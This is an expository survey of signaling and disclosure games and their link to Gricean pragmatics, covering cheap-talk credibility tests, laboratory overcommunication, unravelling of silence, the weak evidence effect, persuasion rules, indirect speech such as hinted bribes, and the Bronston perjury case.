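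Farrell's test also rejects the equilibria in Crawford and Sobel's model whenever the speaker can convey anything. Take the two-group equilibrium with b at 0.12. Applicants with abilities above 0.59 would gain if they could say so and be believed, since they would get a job at 0.80 instead of 0.63, and nobody else would gain by making the claim. But the employer would then offer the rest of the high group a job at 0.43. An applicant at 0.55, who wants 0.67, would therefore also claim to be above 0.59, and the employer could no longer take the claim literally.

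Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed a milder test in 2008, which rejects an equilibrium only if the lowest type would rather reveal itself. With b at 0.08, an applicant with no ability wants a job at 0.08. In the equilibrium with two groups she gets 0.17, so she would do slightly better by revealing her ability and getting 0. With three groups she gets 0.007 and has no reason to reveal it. In general this test selects the equilibrium with the most groups, which Crawford and Sobel also favored.

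However, Farrell and Rabin don't think people always settle on the most informative equilibrium. Suppose a consultant knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She earns 2 if a firm hires her for the right task and 3 if it hires her as a manager to choose the task herself. In one equilibrium she reveals the task before she is hired, but this requires the firm to interpret "I won't tell you until you hire me" as naming one of the tasks, when in English the firm would understand it as a refusal.

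These tests also assume that the speaker can speak only once. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, show that Farrell's test and similar tests no longer apply if the hearer can keep listening, because the speaker can follow a credible message with another.

### From credibility to implicature

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker connected this work to Grice in *Saying and Meaning, Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2006). Grice had argued in 1957 that to mean something is to intend a hearer to believe it, partly because the hearer recognises this intention. But learning that someone wants you to believe something is no reason to believe it unless their wanting this is connected with its truth, a connection that credibility provides.

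For Stalnaker, a message is credible if at least one type of speaker would want the hearer to believe it and it is true of every type that would. Unlike self-signaling, this doesn't require every type the message is true of to want it believed. If only some of them do, the hearer can also infer, as an implicature, that the speaker is one of those.

Franke's *Meaning & inference in case of conflict* (2008) goes further by treating credibility as a special case of the inference that hearers make at each step of iterated best response, rather than as a test applied before the hearer starts reasoning. For example, we can apply this method to the table above and let the applicant say "I'm able", "I'm less able" or "I'd rather not say".

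An employer who takes words literally offers the hard job after "I'm able", the easy job after "I'm less able" and the middle job after "I'd rather not say". The able applicant therefore tells the truth, and the less able one declines to answer. An employer who anticipates this still believes "I'm able", but offers the easy job to anyone who declines to answer. The less able applicant then claims to be able too, so the employer stops believing the claim and offers the middle job. The employer no longer expects anyone to say "I'd rather not say", so if an applicant does, the employer takes it literally and offers the middle job again. If indifferent applicants choose between the two messages at random, nothing changes after that.

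So the message is credible for the first few steps, as in Farrell's test, and then stops being so, as in Rabin's. With Franke's approach, the hearer can also use a message that isn't credible. The employer can ask which applicants would have said it and adjust accordingly, rather than simply believing or ignoring it.

In this game the able applicant can do better if messages sometimes fail to arrive. Blume and colleagues, following the economist Roger Myerson, imagine that the applicant can send a pigeon which arrives only half the time. Suppose only able applicants send it. If it arrives, the employer offers the hard job. If it doesn't, there is a two-thirds chance that the applicant is less able. The easy and middle jobs are then equally good for the employer, who can offer the middle one. The less able applicant gets 2 by sending nothing and would average only 1.5 by sending a pigeon.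 The able applicant averages 2.5, and the employer gains as well. Honesty is possible because silence no longer reveals that an applicant is less able.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experimenters have confirmed the broad prediction that people convey less information when their interests are further apart. John Dickhaut, Kevin McCabe and Arijit Mukherji found this in 1995 in the first test of the model, which used four states and twelve rounds. But people also convey more information than is possible in any equilibrium of the model.

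Cai and Wang (2006) gave this finding its usual name in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. In their experiment the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the hearer chose a number from 1 to 9. The speaker picked a set of possible states, and the hearer saw one number drawn at random from it. Cai and Wang focused on biases so large that a rational hearer should have ignored the message. Speakers were still more truthful than theory predicts, and hearers relied on them more.

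Both sides would have gained on average if hearers had interpreted this extra information correctly, but average payoffs were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin, however, cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk beforehand did better than any equilibrium allows.

Hearers can also lose money by believing too much. In an experiment by Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz, sellers could describe an asset's quality as low, medium or high, or say nothing. Only the seller knew the quality, and interests were so opposed that theory predicted buyers would ignore the descriptions and trade would collapse. Instead, buyers often believed exaggerated descriptions and bid more than the asset was worth. More sales went through than when sellers could not communicate, mostly because buyers overpaid.

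Cai and Wang explain their results partly by level-k reasoning, which works much like iterated best response. It starts with a speaker who tells the truth and a hearer who believes it. The next speaker exaggerates to exploit that hearer, the next hearer discounts the exaggeration, and so on. The messages still carry plenty of information, because if a speaker always adds 0.12 to the truth, a hearer who knows this can subtract it. In an equilibrium the speaker would then add more, but people who reason only a step or two may never reach that step.

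About 75% of Cai and Wang's participants behaved, more than 60% of the time, like one of these types or like someone responding optimally to how people actually played. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found overcommunication among Taiwanese participants and could sort them into levels. Another possible explanation for overcommunication is that people dislike lying, even when it benefits them.

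*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites some experiments in which hearers gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they gave them too little.

Practice did not bring people closer to equilibrium in one of the games that Blume and three other colleagues studied in 2001. The game had the same pattern of incentives as the table above, plus a third type of speaker. In the last five of 40 rounds, speakers in the able applicant's position got their favorite outcome every time, which can't happen in any equilibrium. Speakers in the other applicant's position often imitated them, but some still revealed their position by asking for their own favorite outcome, and there were never enough imitators to make hearers stop believing the message.

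## What should a hearer conclude from silence?

The job applicant in Crawford and Sobel's model can claim any ability she likes, so the employer discounts what she says. An applicant with an exam certificate can choose not to show it, but she can't change the grade on it. Economists call this a disclosure game, because the speaker can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

Suppose the certificate shows one of five grades, from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The employer pays a wage equal to the grade they expect, and every applicant wants as high a wage as possible. If nobody showed a certificate, the employer would expect a 3, the average grade. An applicant with a 5 would gain by showing hers. Once the employer expects this, they assume that a silent applicant has a grade from 1 to 4, and the wage for silence falls to 2.5. Now an applicant with a 4 does better to show her certificate, which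 brings the wage for silence down to 2. Applicants with a 3 then show theirs, followed by those with a 2, and in the end the employer takes silence to mean a 1.

This is the unravelling argument, which *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) traces to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. It has the same form as the inference from "some" to "not all". The employer who hears nothing and the colleague who hears "some students passed" both consider what else the speaker could have said, and rule out the types who would have said it. They expect the stronger message for different reasons: the teacher would say "all" to inform the colleague, while the applicant would show a 5 to earn more. The employer therefore doesn't need to assume that the applicant is cooperative, only that she wants a high wage and can't forge a certificate.

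An applicant might also prove a less exact claim, such as that she got at least a 3. Anyone with a 4 or a 5 would have proved a higher minimum, so the employer should take "at least 3" to mean exactly 3.

Unravelling depends on the employer being able to pay a little more for a slightly better grade. Titova and Zhang point out that it can fail when the hearer has only a few possible actions. Suppose the wage is fixed and the employer hires anyone whose expected grade is 3 or more. If every applicant stays silent, the employer expects a 3 and hires them all. An applicant with a 5 then gains nothing by showing her certificate. The exam game had a similar equilibrium, in which the teacher always said "some" and the colleague always concluded that everyone had passed. If the employer requires an expected grade of 3.5, applicants with anything from 2 to 5 can all get the job by proving "at least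 2", because their average is exactly 3.5.

### When the speaker may have nothing to show

The employer must also know that the applicant has a certificate. In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye studied what happens when a speaker may have no evidence and can't prove that she has none.

Let the applicant's ability be equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let there be a one-half chance that she has no evidence of it. Call the ability that the employer expects after silence s. An applicant with evidence shows it if her ability is above s and otherwise keeps quiet. Silence then has two sources. Half of all applicants have nothing to show, and their average ability is 1/2. A further s/2 have evidence of an ability below s, and their average is s/2. The employer's expectation has to be the average over both groups:

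s = (1/2 × 1/2 + s/2 × s/2) / (1/2 + s/2)

This simplifies to s² + 2s = 1, so s is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Applicants with evidence disclose it only if their ability is above 0.41. About 71% of all applicants stay silent, and seven in ten of those have no evidence. Applicants without evidence lose, because the employer estimates their ability at 0.41 when it averages 0.5. Those hiding evidence gain, because their ability averages only 0.21.

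A hearer can infer less from silence when unsure whether the applicant has evidence, much as they can infer less from "some" when unsure what the teacher knows. If only one applicant in ten lacks evidence, those who have it disclose any ability above 0.24, and this threshold falls to 0.09 if one in a hundred lacks it.

Disclosure may also be costly, because someone has to verify the evidence or because competitors will see it. If every applicant has evidence and showing it costs 0.1, those with abilities below 0.2 stay silent. The employer expects 0.1 from them, which is just what an applicant at 0.2 would be left with after paying the cost. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give an equation that includes both obstacles. When ability is uniform between 0 and 1, it becomes

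q(1/2 − τ + c) = (1 − q)(τ²/2 − cτ)

where q is the chance of having no evidence, c is the cost of disclosure and τ is the ability above which applicants disclose.

| Chance of having no evidence | Threshold if disclosure is free | Threshold if disclosure costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Bertomeu and colleagues then treat the two obstacles as one. Every speaker has a private cost of disclosure, which the hearer can only guess. In Dye's model the cost is zero for a speaker with evidence and infinite for one without. In the older models of costly disclosure it is the same for everyone. The hearer's expectation after silence, s, must satisfy

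s = E(t | t < s + c)

which is the average type among speakers who would rather accept s than pay their cost and reveal themselves.

A cost doesn't always prevent unravelling. If disclosure costs a tenth of what an applicant's ability is worth, every applicant above zero keeps nine-tenths by disclosing. Any silent group would average less than its best members could keep by disclosing, so those members would leave the group, and everyone discloses. Even a fixed cost can fail to keep speakers quiet if very bad types are common enough, because the hearer then interprets silence so harshly that speakers would rather pay to disclose.

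The general model can also have several equilibria. Bertomeu and colleagues choose among them with a version of Farrell's credibility test. A silent speaker could ask the hearer to interpret silence as favorably as any equilibrium allows. This request is credible because exactly the speakers who gain from it would make it, so the test selects the equilibrium with the least disclosure.

Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to publish an earnings forecast. In Dye's model and the fixed-cost models, no company publishes news below a threshold, but many actual forecasts contain bad news. Random costs allow for this, since a company with bad news publishes it if its cost is low enough. However, publishing was only weakly related to earnings. A company whose earnings matched analysts' expectations had about a 34% chance of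 having published a forecast, compared with about 38% for one that beat them by a standard deviation. To reproduce this, the estimated costs have to vary about six times as much as the managers' own expectations do, and roughly a third of them are negative, which means that publishing itself benefits the company. According to the estimates, investors should take silence to mean earnings only 0.11 standard deviations below expectations. They calculated this figure from the published forecasts, assuming that investors are rational, and not from share prices.

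### Speakers with many pieces of evidence

In Dye's model the speaker has at most one piece of evidence, so showing it proves that she is hiding nothing. A speaker with many pieces can't prove this so easily. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) illustrates the difference with parents who tell their children stories about whether hard work pays off, some from their own experience and some from the grandparents. Parents want their children to work hard, so they leave out discouraging stories. The children know this but can't tell how many are missing.

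An encouraging story is then good news in itself, but it also suggests that another run of discouraging stories came before or after it. If families seldom lose stories between generations, these runs are long, and a mildly encouraging story does more harm than good. In the equilibria that Antić and Pei consider reasonable, parents end up passing on only the most encouraging stories. This reverses one of Dye's results. In his model, speakers who are more likely to have evidence are also willing to reveal evidence that is less favourable, because the hearer is less willing to excuse silence.

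### Are people sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling in the laboratory with a simple disclosure game. Speakers disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected hearers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many hearers were not sceptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback.

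So the speakers' silence was a sensible response to the hearers they faced. In the example with five grades, suppose that more than half of employers infer nothing from silence and pay 3, and that applicants can't tell which ones. An applicant with a 2 then gets more than 2 on average by staying silent, even if all the other employers assume the worst and pay 1. Applicants with a 3 or more still disclose. The silent applicants therefore have an average grade of 1.5, and the employers who pay 3 are paying them twice what they should.

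This resembles the overcommunication in cheap talk experiments, and level-k reasoning would explain both. A hearer who takes silence at face value reasons zero steps ahead, a speaker who exploits this reasons one step ahead, and each further stage of unravelling requires one more step. Feedback could replace some of this reasoning, since a hearer who keeps overestimating silent speakers can learn to expect less of them without working out why.

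### Why weak evidence can backfire

A prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence gives the jury some reason to convict, yet jurors may then think the defendant more likely to be innocent than before. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it as an inference from what the prosecutor didn't present. They mention a related model of faint praise by Harris, Corner and Hahn. It fits Grice's example of a teacher whose reference for a philosophy student praised only his English and attendance. Such praise counts against the student only if the writer knows him well enough to have said more.

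Barnett and colleagues give the speaker in the Rational Speech Acts framework a second goal. Besides informing the hearer of the true type t, the speaker wants the hearer to believe t*, which may or may not be true:

S₁(m | t, t*) ∝ exp(α × [log H₀(t | m) + β × log H₀(t* | m)])

The parameter β measures the speaker's bias, and β = 0 gives the ordinary informative speaker. The first term still rules out false messages, so a biased speaker can send only true ones, but can mislead the hearer by choosing among them.

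Suppose the teacher in the exam game wants the colleague to think that everyone passed. With α at 1, the colleague's belief in "only some" after hearing "some" is 0.75 if β is 0, as before. It rises to 0.83 if β is 1 and to 0.90 if β is 2. This teacher is more likely to say "all" when it is true, so a colleague who knows the teacher's preference draws a stronger conclusion from "some".

To test the model, Barnett and colleagues designed a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but a judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. The contestants can't lie, and the judge knows which answer each of them wants.

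Suppose that each of five sticks is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9. There is a 47% chance that their average length is above 5 inches. The contestant who wants a high average then shows the judge a 6-inch stick. If the judge thinks the contestant picked it at random, the chance rises to 54%. If the judge thinks it is the longest of the five, the chance falls to 3%, because the other four would have to average at least 5 inches with none longer than 6.

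The experiment included 723 people who passed the attention checks. Participants first imagined being the contestants, with sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and predicted which stick each contestant would show. They then acted as judges, saw one stick from a new set and rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The first stick favoured the contestant who showed it, by 1 to 4 inches.

| What the participant expected contestants to show | Participants | Average belief in the contestant's side after the weakest evidence |
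|---|---|---|
| The strongest stick | 485 | 34.7 |
| A weaker stick | 238 | 50.1 |

The midpoint of the scale is 50, so weak evidence backfired for the first group and made no difference to the second. The model predicts this if people in the second group don't expect the speaker to choose the strongest evidence. But the first group's 34.7 is far above the 3% that would follow if contestants always showed their best stick. Even these suspicious judges may not have been suspicious enough, or they may have allowed for contestants who choose badly.

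The main competing models don't involve reasoning about the speaker. In the strongest of them, people have a minimum standard for an argument and treat anything below it as evidence against the conclusion. When Barnett and colleagues assumed that all participants reasoned alike, this model fitted the judgments as well as RSA did. RSA did better only after they used each participant's prediction about the contestants to estimate how likely that person was to reason about the speaker. They then estimated a bias of about 2.3. Almost everyone who predicted the strongest stick fitted the pragmatic hearer, and most of the others fitted the literal one. The improvement was modest, and they didn't give the competing model the same information. They note that its minimum standard could also depend on who is speaking.

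The experimenters also didn't assign people to the two groups at random. Those who predicted a weaker stick may have been less attentive, although many gave sensible reasons for the prediction. Everyone played the contestant before playing the judge, which could have prompted them to think about a contestant's motives. Many hearers in Jin and colleagues' experiment weren't sceptical enough, and hearers who haven't just imagined being the speaker may likewise be less wary of weak evidence.

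The speaker in this model is also naive, because she chooses evidence for a hearer who takes it at face value. A cleverer speaker might avoid her strongest evidence to seem neutral if the hearer isn't sure whether she is biased. Some participants who predicted a weaker stick may have reasoned this way.

### Which arguments should a hearer accept?

The rules of the Stick Contest let the judge see only one stick. Speakers often face similar limits because hearers have little time and can take in only so much. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) examines which arguments should persuade a hearer under such limits. In an example from the paper, someone who knows how ten people will vote tells you that three of them support candidate A. This suggests that most of the ten support A if the speaker is a friend, who would pick a representative sample. It is a weak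 argument if the speaker campaigns for A, because a campaigner could make it whenever at least three of the ten supported A.

Grice's cooperative principle doesn't cover a campaigner, who speaks to persuade. Glazer and Rubinstein replace it with a rule for which arguments the hearer should accept. Both speaker and hearer know the rule, and the speaker does whatever is most likely to persuade the hearer under it. The best rule is the one that leads the hearer to make the fewest mistakes.

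In one of their examples there are five facts, and each is equally likely to favour the speaker's request or not. The hearer wants to accept if at least three favour it. The speaker can prove only two. There are 32 possible combinations of facts, and the rules compare as follows:

| The hearer accepts if the speaker proves... | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
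| any two facts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| two neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| two facts from the same group, {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5} | 4 | 0 | 4 |

No rule makes fewer than four mistakes. The last rule works because any three of the five facts include two from the same group, so a speaker with a good case can always persuade the hearer. Suppose the facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward. The hearer should accept the request if the speaker names Alice and Beth as supporters, or Dan and Edward, but not Alice and Dan. A speaker who names Alice and Dan evidently couldn't name two women or two men, so the hearer can conclude that nobody else supports the request, even though gender has nothing to do with its merits.

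Another of their examples concerns weak evidence. An applicant has done two tasks and wants to show that her average performance was better than the population's. Her score on each task is the share of people she beat, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she can reveal only one score. If the employer accepts any score above 1/2, a quarter of decisions are wrong. The best rule is to require a score above 2/3, which reduces wrong decisions to a sixth.

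This is because she will reveal her better score. If that is 0.6, her other score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6. The two add up to 1 or more only if the other score is at least 0.4, which has a probability of one third. Before she said anything the probability was one half, so proving that she beat 60% of people on one task has weakened her case. Revealing a score of 2/3 would leave the probability at one half, and revealing a higher one would raise it.

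So the employer doesn't want to abandon the rule after seeing her score. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this holds for the best rule whenever there are finitely many possible situations and the hearer can only accept or reject. It can fail when the hearer has a third option. The result also depends on what the hearer expects speakers to do. Suppose a television producer wants a guest with firm views. Among the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% have no views and can't fake any, and 30% can pretend to be a hawk or a dove. When a candidate talks like a dove, a producer who only rules out the types who couldn't talk that way puts the chance of a real dove at 40% and declines. But each pretender has to pick a side. If they split evenly, 20% of candidates are real doves and 15% are false ones, so the chance is 57% and the producer should accept.

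In an earlier model, from *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), the merits of a request depend on two aspects, and the hearer can check one of them after the speaker makes a claim. Choosing at random which aspect to check can help the hearer, because the speaker can't tailor a false claim to the check. The hearer can then learn something from the unchecked part of the claim as well.

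Adding an opponent can also help the hearer. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein return to the five facts and let two debaters with opposite aims each prove one. The hearer still sees only two facts but can reduce the number of mistakes from four to three, because the second debater's choice of reply is informative. Under the best rule they describe, a reply can win against one argument and lose against another, even though the five facts are independent and equally important.

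They found signs of this in people's judgments. They asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine disagreeing with a friend about a band, where the friend praises the musician on the far left. About 66% thought it more persuasive to reply that the second musician from the left was terrible than to reply that the fourth was. Complaining about the fourth suggests that the two in between were good. People likewise thought Manila was a better reply than Brussels to an argument about Bangkok.

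As with the two groups of facts, many other rules would work equally well, and the theory doesn't determine which one people will use. A debater who attacks the next musician in some ordering relies on the listener to think of the same ordering.

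## Can a speaker be held to what he only implied?

Speakers sometimes want to be understood and still be able to deny what they meant. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, illustrate this with a driver stopped by a police officer for running a red light. The driver can say nothing and take the ticket, offer the officer $50 to forget about it, or hint at a bribe, for instance by saying that maybe the best thing would be to "take care of it here".

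The driver doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt or honest. Suppose half of all officers are honest, a ticket costs $250, and an arrest for bribery is as bad as losing $2,050.

| | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Offer the bribe openly | $50 | $2,050 | $1,050 |
| Hint | $50 | $250 | $150 |

Hinting at a bribe is the driver's best option because a corrupt officer accepts it and an honest one just writes the ticket. The honest officer understands the hint too, but couldn't prove in court that the driver meant it as a bribe. The driver hints in order to frustrate the honest officer's aim of enforcing the law, so this isn't cooperation in Grice's sense.

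Hinting saves the driver money only if corrupt and honest officers react to it differently. Suppose every officer, corrupt or honest, has a 40% chance of acting on the hint. The driver then has a 40% chance of the same result as an open bribe and a 60% chance of the same result as silence, for an average cost of $570. An average of the other two options can't be cheaper than both of them, so the driver should choose the cheaper of the two, which is an open bribe if fewer than one officer in ten is honest and silence otherwise.

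Pinker and colleagues expect the reactions to differ because the officers run different risks. Innocent drivers sometimes say the same things as guilty ones, so an honest officer who arrests everyone who seems to be hinting will make some false arrests. A corrupt officer risks being caught in a sting operation. If corrupt officers act on vaguer remarks than honest ones do, a driver can often find a remark clear enough for a corrupt officer to act on but too vague for an honest one. He can also start with a very vague remark and become more direct if the officer seems receptive.

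The penalty doesn't have to be legal. A diner without a reservation who wants to offer the head waiter money for a table risks only embarrassment, but will probably still hint at the offer, perhaps by asking about a cancellation. Pinker and colleagues think an open offer is awkward because it treats the head waiter as someone to trade favours with, when he expects the diner to respect his authority over the tables. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker apply the same reasoning to any request that the relationship between speaker and hearer implicitly forbids.

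One objection is that many hints fool nobody. Few adults who receive a late invitation to "come up and see my etchings" expect to look at etchings, so the speaker can't plausibly deny what it meant. Pinker and colleagues accept this, but add that a hint leaves each person unsure what the other has understood. If Harry invites Sally to see his etchings and she declines, both know what he was asking. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she missed the point, and Harry may wonder whether she thinks he missed the refusal. An explicit proposal would remove these doubts and make it harder to carry on as friends. On this view, a denial only has to be possible, not plausible. People should therefore be certain what an explicit proposal means and slightly less certain about even the most obvious hint, which researchers can test by asking them.

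### The Bronston case

The driver's hint protects him only if a court would accept his denial. American courts decided a similar question in the case of Samuel Bronston, whose company made films in Europe and had bank accounts in several countries. The company sought protection from its creditors in 1964, and two years later a creditor's lawyer questioned Bronston under oath about the company's assets.

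The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said, "No, sir." The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." Both answers were true. But Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, which he had used for deposits and cheques totalling more than $180,000. The lawyer didn't follow up on the second answer and went on to ask about accounts in other people's names.

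A jury later convicted Bronston of perjury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Bronston*. The court reasoned that Bronston must have understood "you" to include him personally, or he wouldn't have specified that he was talking about the company.

In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bronston's conviction. It agreed that his reply implied he had never had a personal account, and that people might reasonably infer this in casual conversation. But it held that the perjury statute applies to what a witness states, not to what the statement implies. The lawyer should have noticed that Bronston hadn't answered the question, and could have asked a follow-up. The judges also worried about honest witnesses, who often give unresponsive answers because they are nervous or have misunderstood. If implying something false were perjury, these witnesses might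 have to convince a jury that they hadn't meant to mislead.

The trial judge compared Bronston to someone who enters a shop fifty times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that this answer was even "technically true", because it thought that what a witness states, and so whether it is true, depends on the question as well as the words of the answer.

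The court returned to the issue in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $110,000 from a bank and later another $109,000. When he received a bill for about $269,000 including interest, he disputed it and said he had borrowed $110,000. The court held that a law against false statements to a federal agency doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true, but it agreed that context can help make a statement false. Thompson conceded that his words would have been false if someone had asked him, "Did you borrow $269,000?" The court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether what he actually said was false. Under these two laws, then, speakers are responsible for more than their literal words but not for everything they imply.

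### How can a witness answer someone who distrusts him?

Asher and Lascarides argue that Grice's theory can't explain why Bronston's questioner understood his reply as a "no". They describe the questioner as a prosecutor who already believed that Bronston had held a bank account. He was the creditor's lawyer, and the court's opinion doesn't record what he believed. But their argument doesn't depend on what the questioner believed, because people who know about the Geneva account still understand the reply as a denial, as the real prosecutors evidently did.

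In Asher and Lascarides's version of Grice, hearers rely on several assumptions, including that speakers normally believe what they say and that people who learn what someone wants from a conversation normally adopt that aim. For instance, a colleague who takes a teacher's "some" to mean "not all" assumes that the teacher wants to answer the question.

A hearer who knows about the Geneva account can't reason this way about Bronston. Bronston surely remembers his own account, so he can't sincerely be telling the questioner that he never had one. As with Janet's remark about Valentino's illness, the hearer has no Gricean reason to treat the reply as an answer.

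The argument also applies to outright lies. To understand "No, sir", a hearer has to connect the "no" to the question before it. If this connection depended on the speaker's cooperation, a hearer who knew the speaker was lying could not understand the lie.

Asher and Lascarides reject a possible Gricean argument that a witness's oath to tell the whole truth supplies the missing cooperation. If it did, they argue, the oath would have to commit witnesses to everything they imply, and the Supreme Court would have had no reason to overturn the conviction.

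They distinguish three levels of cooperation instead:

| Level | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Uses words with their ordinary meanings | A spokesman, asked about a gift of suits, says that the senator has reported all his gifts |
| Rhetorical | Replies as a cooperative speaker would, for instance by implying an answer | Bronston mentions his company's account |
| Gricean | Shares the other person's aims | A box-office clerk with no seats in the dress circle offers some in the stalls |

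Bronston cooperated rhetorically without sharing the questioner's aims. People can also share an aim without cooperating rhetorically. If two friends want to get to a restaurant and one suggests driving, the other may reject the suggestion by saying, "But there's no parking."

Asher and Lascarides argue that a reply counts as an answer because of its coherence relation to the question, and that speakers publicly commit themselves to such relations as well as to their words. Asher and Lascarides still have to explain why an unwilling witness would reply this way, and whether he can deny the commitment afterwards.

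### When is it reasonable to hear an answer?

The model is a signaling game in which the questioner is trying to decide what Bronston has committed himself to. He doesn't need to learn whether Bronston had an account, because he already thinks Bronston did.

The witness is one of two types. One likes to misdirect, and wants the questioner to take his answer as a denial that he can later disown. The other is straightforward only in that he doesn't want to mislead the questioner about what he is committing himself to. The questioner expects a denial from either type to be false. The witness can mention the company or refuse to answer. If he mentions the company, the questioner can take this as a "no" or as no answer at all. The first number in each cell is the questioner's payoff and the second is the witness's.

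| Witness | Mentions the company, questioner hears "no" | Mentions the company, questioner hears no answer | Refuses to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes to misdirect | −2, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, −2 |
| Straightforward | 2, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

The questioner gains by getting an answer on the record, but loses if he relies on an answer the witness never really committed to. A witness who refuses to answer loses the jury's trust. A straightforward witness who answers keeps that trust but risks a perjury charge, so Asher and Lascarides give him −1 whether he answers or refuses.

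Let p be the probability that the witness likes to misdirect. If both types mention the company, the questioner's average payoff from hearing "no" is

−2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p

Treating the reply as no answer is worth 0 to the questioner, who should therefore take it as a "no" if p is less than one half. Asher and Lascarides think p usually is that low. Answering a question shows respect for the person who asked it and makes a good impression on a judge and jury, so most witnesses have reason to answer even if they don't share the questioner's aims. The misdirecting witness takes advantage of this. He gets 1 by mentioning the company and −2 by refusing to answer.

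The straightforward witness gets −1 whatever he does, so he could just as well always refuse to answer. Then only a misdirecting witness mentions the company, and a questioner who takes that reply to mean "no" gets −2. Asher and Lascarides list this as an equilibrium in which the questioner still takes it to mean "no", but with these payoffs he would do better to treat it as no answer. The inference is therefore reasonable only if p is low and the questioner also expects straightforward witnesses to reply in this indirect way fairly often.

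### The "no" that Bronston didn't say

The game so far leaves out Bronston's obvious alternative of saying "no" again. Asher and Lascarides argue that a questioner with so much at stake should have asked himself why Bronston didn't.

They therefore add a plain "no" to the game. It is worth 2 to the questioner whichever type says it, −1 to the straightforward witness and −3 to the misdirecting one, who could never disown it. The misdirecting witness therefore never says it. Let x be the probability that a straightforward witness avoids it too. When the questioner notices that Bronston didn't say "no", Bayes' rule raises the probability that he likes to misdirect from p to

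p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)x)

Hearing an answer in the remark about the company is now worth 2 − 4p′. Suppose the questioner starts with p at 0.3:

| Chance that a straightforward witness avoids a plain "no" | Updated probability of misdirection | Value of hearing "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 43% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.68 | −0.73 |

The inference fails only if a straightforward witness would avoid a plain "no" less than about 43% of the time. For a more trusting questioner, who starts with p at 0.1, the threshold is 11%.

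Asher and Lascarides assume that the chance is low enough for the inference to fail. A straightforward witness wants the questioner to understand what he is committing himself to, and a plain "no" is sure to achieve this. But their payoffs don't include this advantage, because the witness gets −1 even when the questioner fails to hear an answer. So the conclusion also depends on an assumption about how straightforward witnesses talk.

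The facts of the case leave it unclear whether Bronston was hiding something. The hearing was about the company's assets, so a witness with nothing to hide might well have thought of the company's account first. But Bronston answered "No, sir" to the question before this one and to both questions that followed, so he was evidently willing to say "no" when it was true.

### Safe and credible implicatures

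The test for whether an implicature is safe adds a message that states it outright, then updates the hearer's beliefs about the speaker to reflect that he didn't use that message. If the hearer's interpretation is still the best one, the implicature is safe. The speaker can't plausibly deny it, and the hearer can treat it as a public commitment.

Farrell's test for credible messages also adds a message to a game, but Farrell was asking whether a hearer should believe a message, while safety concerns what the speaker has committed himself to. The safety test is also easier to carry out, because the hearer only has to consider messages that state the implicature outright, not everything else the speaker might have said.

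Asher and Lascarides show the difference between safety and credibility by changing Bronston's reply slightly. Suppose he had said, "Only my company had an account." Because the lawyer had just asked about Bronston's own accounts, "only" would have excluded Bronston. If the lawyer had then asked, "So did you ever have one, yes or no?", Bronston couldn't have said "yes" without contradicting himself. The denial would have been safe, although nobody who knew about the Geneva account should have believed it. Asher and Lascarides think the perjury conviction would then have stood.

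Under the test, the hearer of this reply only needs to assume that it responds to the question. A plain "no" requires the same assumption, so Bronston would have had no reason to prefer one to the other, and the hearer could learn nothing from his not saying "no". His actual reply requires the hearer to assume more, because he could claim that he was only adding something about Swiss bank accounts, without saying anything about his own.

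Asher and Lascarides object that the bribery model can't distinguish these two replies, because both only imply a denial. Pinker and colleagues could answer that they measure how direct a remark is partly by how many of its possible meanings are innocent, and "only" leaves Bronston fewer of these. But they would still need a theory of which meanings a remark can have in a given conversation, which coherence relations are supposed to provide.

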